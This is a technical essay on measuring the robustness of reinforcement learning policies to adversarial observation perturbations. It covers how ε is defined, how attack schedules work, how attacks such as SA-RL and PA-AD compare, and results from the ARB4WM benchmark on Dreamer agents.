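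When a policy's reward is close to the floor, the lowest reward possible in the task, a curve can no longer distinguish strong attacks from weaker ones. At ε = 0.008, an A2C policy for Pong scored between −21.0 and −20.8 under all eight versions of the attacks that Qiaoben and colleagues compared. Identifying the best attack would require smaller values of ε. Some of their plots also mark the lowest reward for each task to show how much further the return could fall. If the floor isn't clear from the task's rules, it can be estimated by training a policy to collect as little reward as possible. Qiaoben and colleagues train such a policy in the first stage of their own attack.

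### An episode with ten decisions

Much depends on the structure of the task. For example, an episode might have ten decisions, with one point for each correct action. The attacker can flip one decision at ε = 0.01, another at 0.02, and so on up to 0.10.

In the first version of the task, a wrong action earns no point, but the episode continues. The return falls by one point at each critical epsilon, from 10 to 0. A classifier tested on ten images with the same critical epsilons would have a curve of the same shape.

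In the second version, the decision that flips at 0.01 comes third, after one that flips at 0.05 and one that flips at 0.08. A wrong action at the third decision ends the episode early, and success means reaching the episode's normal end.

| ε | Return, first version | Return, second version | Success, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
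| 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten thresholds are the same in both versions, but at ε = 0.01 the return falls to 9 in the first and 2 in the second. In the second version, the thresholds of decisions four to ten have no effect on the curve because the attacked episode never reaches those decisions.

The order of the decisions affects return but not success. If the fatal decision came tenth instead of third, the return at ε = 0.01 would fall only from 10 to 9, while success would still fall from 1 to 0. In the first version, success stays at 1 even when every action is wrong, because nothing ends the episode early.

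The example simplifies real tasks by keeping the thresholds fixed. In most environments, a wrong action leads to new observations, and the policy's decisions there have their own thresholds.

### Critical epsilons for whole episodes

Like a classifier's accuracy curve, a success-rate curve can be a survival function of critical epsilons, but only under two conditions.

The first is that the evaluator fixes the start state and every random draw, both in the environment and in the policy. In a simulator this means reusing the same random seed. The outcome of the episode then depends only on the perturbations. The second is that the attacker is optimal for each episode separately. Episode i then has a critical epsilon εᵢ*, the smallest limit at which some sequence of perturbations makes it fail. It fails at every larger limit too, since the same perturbations are still allowed. Over N episodes,

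success rate at ε = share of episodes with εᵢ* > ε.

The second condition is demanding, because an attacker that is optimal for each episode has to know the random draws in advance. The attacker in the definition of S(ε) does not know them and chooses the attack that works best on average. Suppose three random outcomes are equally likely. At ε = 0.01, the only useful attack makes the policy fail under the first outcome. At ε = 0.02, a second attack becomes available, which makes the policy fail under the other two outcomes but not the first. An attacker that cannot foresee the outcome switches to the second attack, so the success rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3. With this switch, the episode with the first outcome goes from failure to success, so it has no single threshold. An attacker that knew the outcome would pick the right attack each time, and the success rate at ε = 0.02 would be 0. The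 survival curve therefore lies on or below S(ε).

A reward curve combines many thresholds for every episode. In Pong the return is a whole number from −21 to 21. For each value k from −20 to 21, one can ask at which ε an attacker can first push the return of a given episode below k. Each k has its own survival curve, the share of episodes that still return at least k, and the average return is

−21 + the sum of these 42 curves.

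The success-rate curve for winning the game is one of the 42 curves, the one for k = 1. Very different mixtures can have the same sum, so a point on a reward curve does not show what a typical episode looked like.

In FetchReach, for example, a robot arm has to reach a target. Zheng and colleagues report an average return of 0.99 without an attack and −0.10 under their strongest attacks, with almost no variation in either case. Under another trained attacker, the average was 0.31 and the standard deviation was 0.50. If returns lie between −0.10 and 0.99 and average 0.31, their standard deviation can be at most 0.53, which happens when every episode ends at one extreme or the other. So most episodes probably ended near 0.99 or near −0.10, with slightly under 40% near the top, and few if any returned about 0.31.

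### How the plot reached reinforcement learning

Huang and colleagues plotted average return against ε in February 2017, two years before Göpfert and colleagues gave robustness curves their name. They drew the plots for four Atari games and three training algorithms, with separate lines for perturbations under the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. They said they tried several values of ε because, if the attacks worked, small perturbations should be enough to lower performance, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found for image classifiers. Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2017 paper. Huang and colleagues therefore explicitly linked the attack and the expected result to image classification, but they did not name an existing type of plot as their model.

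Qiaoben and colleagues plot the same quantities for Atari games and simulated robots, also without referring to a classifier curve. Zheng and colleagues instead fix ε for each task, for example at 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant, and plot how the victim's return falls as the attacker trains.

The more recent *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does call its task-level plots "robustness curves". It cites RobustBench and other work on image classifiers, but not the papers by Göpfert, Risse and their colleagues that defined and developed the term. The plot probably came to reinforcement learning with the attacks, since FGSM has a single setting, ε, and varying it is the obvious experiment.

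Reinforcement learning studies have often used the plot to compare attacks on the same victim policy, with the lowest curve showing the strongest attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) uses it this way for policies trained with three algorithms. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three attacks on walking robots and plots speed and failure rate as well as reward. Failure rate is one minus success rate, so its curve rises with ε.

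Other papers compare defences. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) varies ε in four environments but attacks only with random perturbations, so its curves show tolerance to noise and may lie far above the ideal curve. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) uses a much stronger attack but gives results at only three values of ε per environment.

These sweeps are mostly supplementary experiments, and the main comparisons usually use one standard ε per environment. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the standard limits so that its results can be compared with earlier ones. RobustBench fixes ε for the same reason.

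As an early alternative to the curve, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (2019) proposed training an attacker under a maximum budget and reporting the "adversarial regret", the return the victim loses because of the attack. This measures the drop at one budget but doesn't show how the policy behaves at smaller ones.

### ARB4WM

ARB4WM, published in June 2026, is a benchmark built around full curves. It tests four agents from the Dreamer family, which use a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will change. The agents compress each camera image into a short internal description, combine it with a memory of what came before, and learn to act partly from episodes simulated by the world model. The four agents, Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, differ mainly in how they learn the internal description.

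Ten of the 20 simulated tasks come from MetaWorld, where a robot arm has to do things such as press a button, close a window or slide a plate, and the measure is success rate. The other ten come from the DeepMind Control Suite and include balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk. The measure for these is return, on a scale up to 1,000.

The attacker has white-box access and perturbs the camera images under an ℓ∞ limit. Zhang, Tan and colleagues use five attack objectives, which target different parts of the agent, and run each with one step, as in FGSM, and with ten steps, as in PGD. They use random noise as a baseline and average every result over 20 runs, with the same 20 random seeds throughout.

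For each benchmark and agent, the main plots show one curve for each combination of objective and number of steps, averaged over the ten tasks. The table gives the average height of these curves across the range of ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, for random noise and for one of the five objectives. That objective makes what the agent infers from an image disagree with what its world model had predicted.

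| Agent | MetaWorld: clean | Random noise | Attack | Control Suite: clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Without an attack, all four agents complete nearly every MetaWorld task, so clean performance barely predicts how they differ under perturbation. This is clearest for Dreamer-Pro, which starts only 3 percentage points below the best agents, but its average falls to 0.63 even under random noise. The other three tolerate noise fairly well and lose much more to the optimised attack. Dreamer handles noise better than R2-Dreamer on MetaWorld but does worse under attack, so the noise curves would rank these two incorrectly for robustness to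 attack.

The ideal curves must be lower than these, because the objective in the table was the most damaging of the five for only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task.

The MetaWorld and Control Suite columns are not directly comparable because MetaWorld measures success rate and Control Suite measures return. A robot arm that presses the button slowly still counts as a full success, but a figure that runs too slowly gets a lower return.

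Averaging over tasks also hides the shape of the individual curves. According to Zhang, Tan and colleagues, performance on some tasks collapses abruptly once ε passes a small threshold. If ten tasks each went from complete success to complete failure at a different ε, their average would fall in ten small steps, like the return in the first version of the ten-decision example. The averaged plot can therefore slope gently even if every task collapses suddenly. The paper's appendix plots each of the 20 tasks separately, and those curves are a better guide to a particular use than the average.

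The separate curves are noisier than an average over ten tasks. With 20 runs per task, the standard error is 0.11 for a success rate near 0.5 on one task and at most about 0.035 for the average. An abrupt fall from near 1 to near 0 is far too large to be sampling error, but a difference of 0.1 between two agents on one task could easily be. The 20 seeds vary only the evaluation, so they don't measure how much retraining the agents would change the curves.

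The benchmark also supports the point about early mistakes. Perturbing only the first half of an episode generally did more damage than perturbing only the second half, even though the number of attacked images was the same.

An evaluator can draw success-rate curves like those for MetaWorld for any system that acts in an environment, however it was trained, provided there is a test of whether it completed the task. This includes vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. They may have no reward function, in which case success rate is the obvious choice for the vertical axis.

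## What epsilon measures when a policy is attacked

The ε on the horizontal axis of a policy's robustness curve can stand for different limits. Two curves are comparable only if they use the same norm and units, if ε limits the perturbation per step in both or per episode in both, and if the attacker may perturb the same steps.

### The norm

Changing the norm can alter both the shape and the scale of a robustness curve, for policies as well as classifiers. Reinforcement learning papers often use more than one norm. Qiaoben and colleagues use ε for both an ℓ∞ limit of 0.07 to 0.15 on simulated robots and an ℓ2 limit of 0.001 to 0.014 on Atari games. Mohan and colleagues use different norms for different agents. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) attacks Atari policies under ℓ∞ limits of 0.01 to 0.05 but states its guarantees for ℓ2 limits of 0.001 to 0.005.

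The smallest of those ℓ∞ limits, 0.01, allows a much larger ℓ2 change than the largest ℓ2 limit, 0.005, even though the number is only twice as large. On an 84 × 84 frame, a common size for Atari policies, changing all 7,056 pixels by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √7,056 = 0.84, which is 168 times the ℓ2 limit.

The gap is much smaller when observations are physical measurements. CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, has four values per observation, so an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows an ℓ2 length of up to 2ε. The simulated robot Humanoid has 376 values per observation, which allows about 19ε.

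Even "an ℓ2 limit of ε" is ambiguous. Qiaoben and colleagues define ε as the limit on the perturbation's length, but their formula for a gradient step multiplies the step size by √d, where d is the number of values in the observation. If the limit scales the same way, ε limits the root-mean-square change per pixel. For their Pong limit of 0.004 and a frame of 7,056 pixels, the permitted length is 0.004 under the first reading and 0.34 under the second. The second seems more likely, because under the first the typical change per pixel would be about 0.00005, a twentieth of the ℓ∞ limit at which attacks by Huang and colleagues often halved the return.

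### Units for pixels and for physical states

Every pixel has the same range, so an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255 allows one brightness step per pixel in any game. Physical measurements have no common range, so the same ε can allow a small error in one and a large error in another. According to *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, a CartPole episode ends when the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees. With ε = 0.07 on the raw values, an attacker can shift the reported position by 3% of the 2.4-unit limit. The same ε allows an angle error of 4 degrees, a third of the 12-degree limit, if the program stores the angle in radians, but less than 1% of that limit if it stores degrees.

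To avoid this problem, researchers usually normalise observations, subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues apply their ℓ∞ limits to normalised observations in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Hopper and Ant. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) also normalises, so that differences in scale between values do not affect the test.

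Hopper's limit of 0.07 then means 0.07 standard deviations of each value. If a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians and its velocity has one of 3 radians per second, the attacker can misreport the angle by up to 0.014 radians, or 0.8 degrees, and the velocity by up to 0.21 radians per second. At 0.15, the limit for Ant, both errors would be about twice as large.

Normalisation can make comparisons between policies unfair, because σ usually comes from the observations that each policy collected in training. For example, on the same robot, joint velocity might have a σ of 2 under a cautious policy and 4 under a vigorous one. At ε = 0.07, the attacker can then misreport the velocity by up to 0.14 for the cautious policy and 0.28 for the vigorous one. The cautious policy may get the higher curve partly because it faced a weaker attacker. A fair comparison needs the same σ for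 both policies, or an axis in physical units.

Published limits also vary for the same robot. For Walker2d, Qiaoben and colleagues used 0.15, while Sun and colleagues used 0.075. Both tested an undefended policy against the same type of trained attacker. The average return was 880 in the first study and 437 in the second, despite its smaller limit. An ideal curve cannot rise with ε, so the studies must also differ in something else, such as the victim policy, the scaling or the attacker's training.

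For images, human eyesight offers a rough guide to choosing ε, since the change should be too small to notice, or at least too small to alter the true label. A policy receives a joint angle as a number, so a person can't judge by eye whether an error of 0.8 degrees is small enough. Ordinary sensor error is a natural alternative basis for choosing ε.

*RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, includes a setting that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125σ to each value in Hopper's observations at every step. This noise changes a value by more than 0.07σ about 58% of the time, and by more than 0.15σ about 23% of the time. By this standard, an attacker limited to 0.07 makes errors no larger than those of a moderately noisy sensor. The comparison is approximate, since the two limits may rest on different estimates of σ. It also covers only the size of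 the errors and ignores the attacker's ability to choose their direction.

### Limits per step and per episode

Under a per-step limit, the attacker can change every observation by up to ε, and whatever it leaves unused at one step is lost. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, limit the whole episode instead. If δₜ is the perturbation at step t and the episode has H steps, their attacker must satisfy

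√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + … + ‖δ_H‖₂²) ≤ B

This is the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations joined into one long vector. If each step has an ℓ2 limit of ε, every term in the sum is at most ε², so the sum is at most Hε². The matching limit for the episode is therefore

B = ε√H

For H = 100 and ε = 0.02, B = 0.02 × 10 = 0.2.

| Steps in the episode | B for ε = 0.02 | ε for B = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
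| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.0063 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

These lengths are realistic. Kumar and colleagues test a version of Pong that ends after one point, which typically takes about 100 steps. Sun and colleagues use the same conversion with H = 1,000 for walking robots and H = 2,500 for Atari games. The same B therefore allows five times as much perturbation per step in one-point Pong as in a game of 2,500 steps.

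The conversion works in only one direction. Every attacker that stays within 0.02 at each of 100 steps also stays within B = 0.2, but an attacker with B = 0.2 can also use perturbations of 0.04 at 25 steps, 0.1 at four steps or 0.2 at a single step. In Pong, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the policy's actions matter most when the ball is close to the paddle, so an attacker should save its perturbations for those moments. Their attack on DQN policies perturbs an observation only if the wrong action would reduce the victim's return by a large enough amount, according to the victim's own estimates.

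Since no single step can exceed B, the ideal return under an episode limit of 0.2 lies between two per-step values:

return at 0.2 per step ≤ return at B = 0.2 ≤ return at 0.02 per step

A guarantee for B = 0.2 therefore also holds for ε = 0.02 per step. But a return measured at B = 0.2 cannot simply be replotted at ε = 0.02, because the attacker may have used perturbations up to ten times as large.

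Under the ℓ∞ norm, per-step and per-episode limits are equivalent, because the largest change in an episode is at most ε exactly when the largest change at every step is at most ε. Converting a per-step ℓ∞ limit into B requires both the number of steps, H, and the number of values in each observation, d, which gives B = ε√(dH). For 84 × 84 frames, H = 100 and ε = 0.02, B is 16.8, compared with 0.2 if d is left out.

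When a policy sees several recent frames at once, each frame stays in the input for several steps, so the meaning of ε also depends on whether the attacker can alter a frame more than once. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker alter a frame only when it first arrives, and the policy keeps the altered version. They reason that an attacker may control what the agent observes without controlling its memory of earlier observations. An attacker who could alter all the stored frames again at every step would be stronger at the same ε.

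A limit can also apply to the number of perturbations instead of their size. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu) reports CartPole experiments in which each perturbation forces the victim to take its worst action, and the attacker is penalized for every observation it changes. The maximum return is 500. In training, an attacker limited to five changes reduced the return by 462.5 for a DQN policy, 224 for an A2C policy and 268 for a policy trained with PPO, another common algorithm. Trained attackers that made seven to nine changes on average reduced the return of each policy by about 490. These results could also be plotted as a curve, but its horizontal axis would be the number of changed observations, which cannot be converted into ε.

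### Which steps the attacker perturbs

Attacks with a per-step limit usually perturb every time step, but an attacker may be unable to compute or deliver perturbations that often. ARB4WM therefore compares six attack schedules on four Control Suite tasks, at ℓ∞ limits of 0, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the three non-zero limits are about 10/255, 20/255 and 31/255, all above the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10.

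Each score below is the average height of a curve under the same attack as in the earlier ARB4WM table. The last column gives the four agents' mean score under random noise on the same schedule.

| Perturbed frames | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| First half | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
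| Second half | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Every second | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

First-half attacks did more damage than second-half attacks for all four agents, but the agents share the same four tasks, so this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

Attacks on every fourth or sixth frame did little more damage than noise. A stronger attack, which lowers the agent's own estimate of its future reward, still had some effect when applied to every fourth frame. R2-Dreamer scored 0.89 under this attack and 0.95 under noise.

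The sparse attacks were also smaller in total, because the limit per frame stayed the same. Perturbing one frame in four halves the largest possible ℓ2 length over the episode, since √(1/4) = 1/2. The experiment shows that sparse attacks are weak at a fixed limit per frame. Under a fixed episode limit B, the attacker could have doubled the perturbation on each attacked frame, and the result could be different.

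### Does the damage last in the agent's memory?

Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the timing results to the agent's memory, since early errors have more time to affect later decisions. Clean images correct the memory if they arrive often enough, which would explain why sparse attacks do little.

In a simplified version of their formula, each false image adds an error of 1 to the memory, and half of the existing error remains after each step. Attacking every frame raises the error toward 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Attacking every fourth frame makes the error peak at about 1.07 and fall to about 0.13 before the next false image.

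This quick recovery makes the damage from first-half attacks hard to explain. An error of 2 would shrink to 0.002 after ten clean frames, and half an episode in these tasks is hundreds of steps long. If 99% of the error remained after each step, it would last much longer, but then attacks on every fourth frame would build up about a quarter of the full error, probably enough to do noticeable damage. The explanation could still be right, since a real memory has many components and some may recover faster than others, but it needs more than one rate of recovery.

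The position of the robot may matter more than its memory. A walking robot that falls during the first half of the episode has to get up again, even if its memory is perfect. Early attacks also leave more time to lose reward, as Zhang, Tan and colleagues note.

In CartPole, early attacks can be the most effective even when the policy has no memory. Behzadan and Hsu define their victim policies as functions of the current state alone, and their trained attackers still concentrated on the first steps. This contradicted an earlier assumption that attacks work best near the end of an episode. Early attacks probably work best here because CartPole gives one point per step until the pole falls, so the attacker gains most by making it fall immediately.

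To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could leave the robot where it is after a first-half attack but rebuild the agent's memory from the true images and the actions it took. If performance recovered, the damage was in the memory. In the reverse test, the evaluator would keep the corrupted memory and move the simulated robot to where it would have been without the attack. The evaluator could also run the same attack schedules on policies without memory, which should show a smaller difference between early and late attacks if corrupted memory is the cause.

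### Labelling the axis

For a policy that sees camera images, a complete label might be "ℓ∞ limit per step, in units of 1/255, all frames, each frame perturbed once". For Hopper, it might be "ℓ∞ limit per step, in standard deviations of each value, all steps", with the standard deviations listed and kept the same for every policy in the plot. A curve plotted against B also needs the episode length H so that readers can work out the corresponding limit per step. If the attacker perturbs only some steps, the label should give the schedule and state whether the limit on each attacked step stays the same as the number of attacked steps changes.

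## How the attack used determines the curve

A point on a policy's robustness curve can lie almost anywhere, depending on the attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports average scores for one DQN policy in Pong under random noise and six attacks, all with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.0002. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that limit is about a twentieth of one 8-bit step. The policy scored 21, the maximum, under random noise. The six attacks lowered its score to 20, 15, 14, −10, −14 and −21, the minimum.

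### Upper bounds and the lower envelope

The ideal curve J(ε) is the lowest expected return that any attacker can cause with perturbations of size at most ε. Every real attack is one of these attackers, so the expected return under it is at least J(ε). Apart from sampling error, a measured curve is therefore an upper bound on the ideal curve, and a better attack can lower the measured curve at any ε.

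If an evaluator runs K attacks, with expected returns J₁(ε), …, J_K(ε), the best estimate is their lower envelope:

L(ε) = min { J₁(ε), J₂(ε), …, J_K(ε) }

The envelope is still an upper bound on J(ε), but it is the tightest one these attacks can give. Its value may come from different attacks at different ε.

When evaluators run several attacks on an image classifier, they keep the worst result for each image. Doing the same for each episode of a policy can give a curve that is too low. Suppose two attacks each reduce the return from 10 to 0 in half of all episodes, independently. The average return under each attack is 5. Pairing the episodes and keeping the lower return from each pair gives an average of 2.5, but an attacker could only achieve that by knowing in advance which attack would work. For policies, evaluators should average the returns under each attack first, then take the lowest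 average.

Averaging over attacks has the opposite fault, because weak attacks pull the result up. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* compares two robustly trained policies for the two-legged robot Walker by their average return across noise and four attacks. SA-PPO, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained with their 2020 regulariser, has the higher average, 3,259 to 3,178, but the lower return under the strongest attack on each policy, 1,042 to 1,224. With 50 episodes per attack, this last difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it is safest to treat the two policies as about equally weak under those attacks.

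### Why attacks from image classification can be weak

The first attacks on policies were designed only to change the current action, much as an attack on a classifier changes the label. MinBest, the attack by Huang and colleagues, lowers the probability of the policy's preferred action. MaxDiff, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the action probabilities differ as much as possible from those at the true observation. Both have the weakness shown in the earlier grid example, and many wrong actions are also harmless. For example, a Pong paddle that moves up instead of staying still while the ball is at the other end of the screen usually has time to move back.

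Choosing the moments of attack more carefully doesn't solve this. Qiaoben and colleagues construct a second grid where an attacker that can decide when to perturb, but not which wrong action results, may perturb the victim at the right square and still send it away from the trap.

A third attack, MinQ, does look ahead, by pushing the victim towards the action with the lowest future reward according to the victim's own estimates. Those estimates are only valid if nobody interferes after the current step. Suppose the victim loses 3 points by taking action A and then recovers. Action B loses it only 1 point but leads onto a narrow bridge, where one more false observation would lose it 20. An undisturbed victim crosses the bridge safely, so its estimates rank A as the worse action and MinQ chooses A. An attacker who can still interfere at the bridge should choose B. Robust SARSA has the same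 weakness in principle, although it trains a separate and more stable network to estimate future reward.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that each of these types of attack misses the worst case in at least one environment. They can still be strong in some environments. In the Pong example, MinBest with momentum, a variant that carries over part of each previous step, reached −14.

### Attackers that aim at low return

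For a fixed victim, finding the best attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The victim and the original environment together form a new environment, in which the attacker's action is the false observation and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this in 2021 to train attackers with ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, a method that later papers call SA-RL. At each step, a neural network sees the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the method projects back into the permitted region. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's weights, but it must be able to run the victim many times. On the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah, SA-RL made the victim run backwards and receive a large negative return, while Robust SARSA made it stop moving and receive a small positive one.

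The drawback of SA-RL is that it must search over perturbations with as many numbers as the observation, which means thousands for an image. In the Pong example above, SA-RL was the attack that reduced the score only to 20.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduces PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), an attack with two components. The director, trained with reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to change the victim's action probabilities. The actor uses gradients to find the permitted observation that changes them furthest in that direction. For example, if the victim has three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the director might choose a shift from the first action to the third, and the actor might find an observation that produces 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Atari games have at most 18 actions, so the director has far fewer numbers to choose than an SA-RL attacker.

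This division doesn't exclude the best attack. The paper proves that some optimal attacker always pushes the probabilities as far as ε allows in its chosen direction, so searching over directions is enough. The proof assumes that the director and actor both solve their problems exactly. In practice, the director's training may stop short of the optimum, and for victims that choose actions at random, the actor solves only an approximate version of its problem. PA-AD also needs white-box access. In MountainCar, a small task with a lowest possible return of −200, PA-AD lowered the victim's return to −199.45, while SA-RL lowered it to −128 after the same number of training steps.

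The two-stage attack by Qiaoben and colleagues first trains a "deceptive" policy to collect as little reward as possible, without involving the victim. It then perturbs each observation so that the victim's action probabilities come as close as possible to those of the deceptive policy. This second stage is an ordinary targeted attack, like making a classifier return a chosen label, so PGD can carry it out. The deceptive policies for the simulated robots needed only 1,000 training steps.

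The method relies on the victim being able to follow the deceptive policy. If ε is too small, the victim may copy only some of its actions, and a plan that depends on all of them can fail. Qiaoben and colleagues prove that their attack beats a given rival only when the two policies are close enough.

Their results for undefended policies, averaged over 50 episodes under ℓ∞ limits, are as follows.

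| Attack | Ant, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.07 | Walker2d, ε = 0.15 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,861 | 3,290 | 4,491 | 7,102 |
| Random noise | 5,528 | 2,850 | 4,275 | 5,336 |
| MinQ | 5,071 | 2,090 | 4,131 | 5,584 |
| MaxDiff | 1,648 | 1,869 | 902 | 1,799 |
| Robust SARSA | 413 | 2,808 | 1,299 | 339 |
| SA-RL | −493 | 637 | 880 | −658 |
| Two-stage | −841 | 112 | −30 | −315 |

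Random noise lowers the return by between 5% and 25%, while the two-stage attack brings it below 120 on every robot. SA-RL is stronger on HalfCheetah, so three of the lower envelope's values come from the two-stage attack and one from SA-RL. The choice among the older attacks matters a lot. Robust SARSA nearly stops Ant but harms Hopper no more than random noise does.

### The same attack with different settings

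The same attack can give very different results in different papers. Robust SARSA left Hopper with 2,808 points in the table above, but *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports 794 for the same attack on an undefended Hopper policy at ε = 0.075. That limit is slightly larger than the one in the table, but the difference can hardly explain a gap of about 2,000 points. Both groups used policies released by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, though possibly not the same one. Tuning is a likely explanation, because the lower score comes from the strongest of 30 attacks, each using a separately trained value network.

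SA-RL is especially sensitive to its settings. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tried 216 combinations of learning rates and other training settings against a Walker policy that earned 4,472 without an attack. Only one combination reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. An evaluator who tried 30 of the combinations at random would have had a 14% chance of finding that one. For PA-AD, about a tenth of the combinations reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth to between 1,000 and 2,000.

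Even well-tuned attackers of one kind can miss a weakness that another kind finds. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, five trained attackers reduced the return of the regularised Ant policy described earlier to about 2,700. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* appears to test the same policy, labelled SA-PPO, since the returns without an attack and under random noise are identical in the two papers. There, PA-AD reduced the return to −1,296 at the same ε.

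### The case of RADIAL-DQN

In 2021, PA-AD overturned a published robustness result for the Atari game RoadRunner. Oikarinen and colleagues had trained policies with RADIAL, which adds a penalty based on the worst loss that perturbations within the limit could cause. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested two of these policies, one trained with DQN and one with A3C, an algorithm closely related to A2C. These are the average returns over 50 episodes at ε = 3/255.

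| Attack | RADIAL-DQN | RADIAL-A3C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,102 | 30,854 |
| Random noise | 23,766 | 30,690 |
| MinQ | 39,866 | 29,988 |
| MinBest with momentum | 35,598 | 29,936 |
| MaxDiff | 18,994 | 31,170 |
| MinBest | 9,808 | 30,198 |
| PA-AD | 1,366 | 29,768 |

The paper's text summarizes the DQN agent's reward as more than 10,000 under the attacks that Oikarinen and colleagues had reported and more than 1,000 under PA-AD. But in the paper's own tests, the reward under one of the earlier attacks was just under 10,000.

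The choice of attack also determines which policy looks better. RADIAL-DQN leads by about 10,000 points under MinQ but trails by more than 28,000 under PA-AD. MinBest also ranks the two policies correctly, so an evaluator who ran all the older attacks and took the lower envelope would have found the right order, but would have overestimated RADIAL-DQN's return about sevenfold.

At ε = 1/255, RADIAL-DQN still earned a reward of 38,214 under PA-AD, so the stronger attack barely changes the curve at this limit, although it does change it at another. The defence dates from 2020, so these results don't show how current training methods perform.

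### Which attack objective is strongest in ARB4WM

The five attacks in ARB4WM all use gradients but differ in the quantity they target. Policy divergence, like MaxDiff, moves the agent's action probabilities away from their clean-image values. Policy entropy makes the agent's choice of action more random. Value suppression lowers the agent's estimate of its future reward. Latent drift changes the agent's internal description of the scene and its memory. Dynamics consistency, used in the earlier ARB4WM tables, targets the agreement between the image and the world model.

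Zhang, Tan and colleagues counted how often each objective gave the smallest area under the curve across the 80 combinations of agent and task, averaging the one-step and ten-step versions.

| Objective | Cases in which it was strongest |
|---|---|
| Value suppression | 32 |
| Policy entropy | 28 |
| Policy divergence | 12 |
| Latent drift | 4 |
| Dynamics consistency | 4 |

An evaluator who used only value suppression would have missed the strongest objective in 48 of the 80 cases. The objectives are ranked by area, so the strongest one may still be weaker than another at some values of ε.

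The success of value suppression is a little surprising, because a Dreamer agent chooses actions with its policy network and doesn't use its value estimates while acting. The attack probably works because an image that lowers the value estimate also changes the internal representation that the policy network takes as input, so the agent acts as if its situation were worse than it is.

ARB4WM's summary score for each agent is the average area under its robustness curves for the five attack objectives and random noise. On MetaWorld, R2-Dreamer scores 0.61 by this measure but 0.47 under policy entropy, the objective that damages it most. Its area under the strongest possible attack may be well below 0.47, since the benchmark includes no attacker trained to minimise return.

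### Signs that an attack has failed

Researchers who attack image classifiers look for signs that an attack is broken. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* explains that this is necessary because a few hundred samples are enough to estimate an average over random conditions, but the worst case can't be found by sampling. A defence may also make attacks fail by distorting the gradients, without reducing the number of damaging inputs. In a talk on lessons from such evaluations, Carlini (2019) gives two tests: an iterated attack should always do better than a one-step attack, and an attack without a limit should eventually bring accuracy to zero. By the same reasoning, an optimised perturbation should do more harm than random noise.

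All three tests carry over to policies, with some changes.

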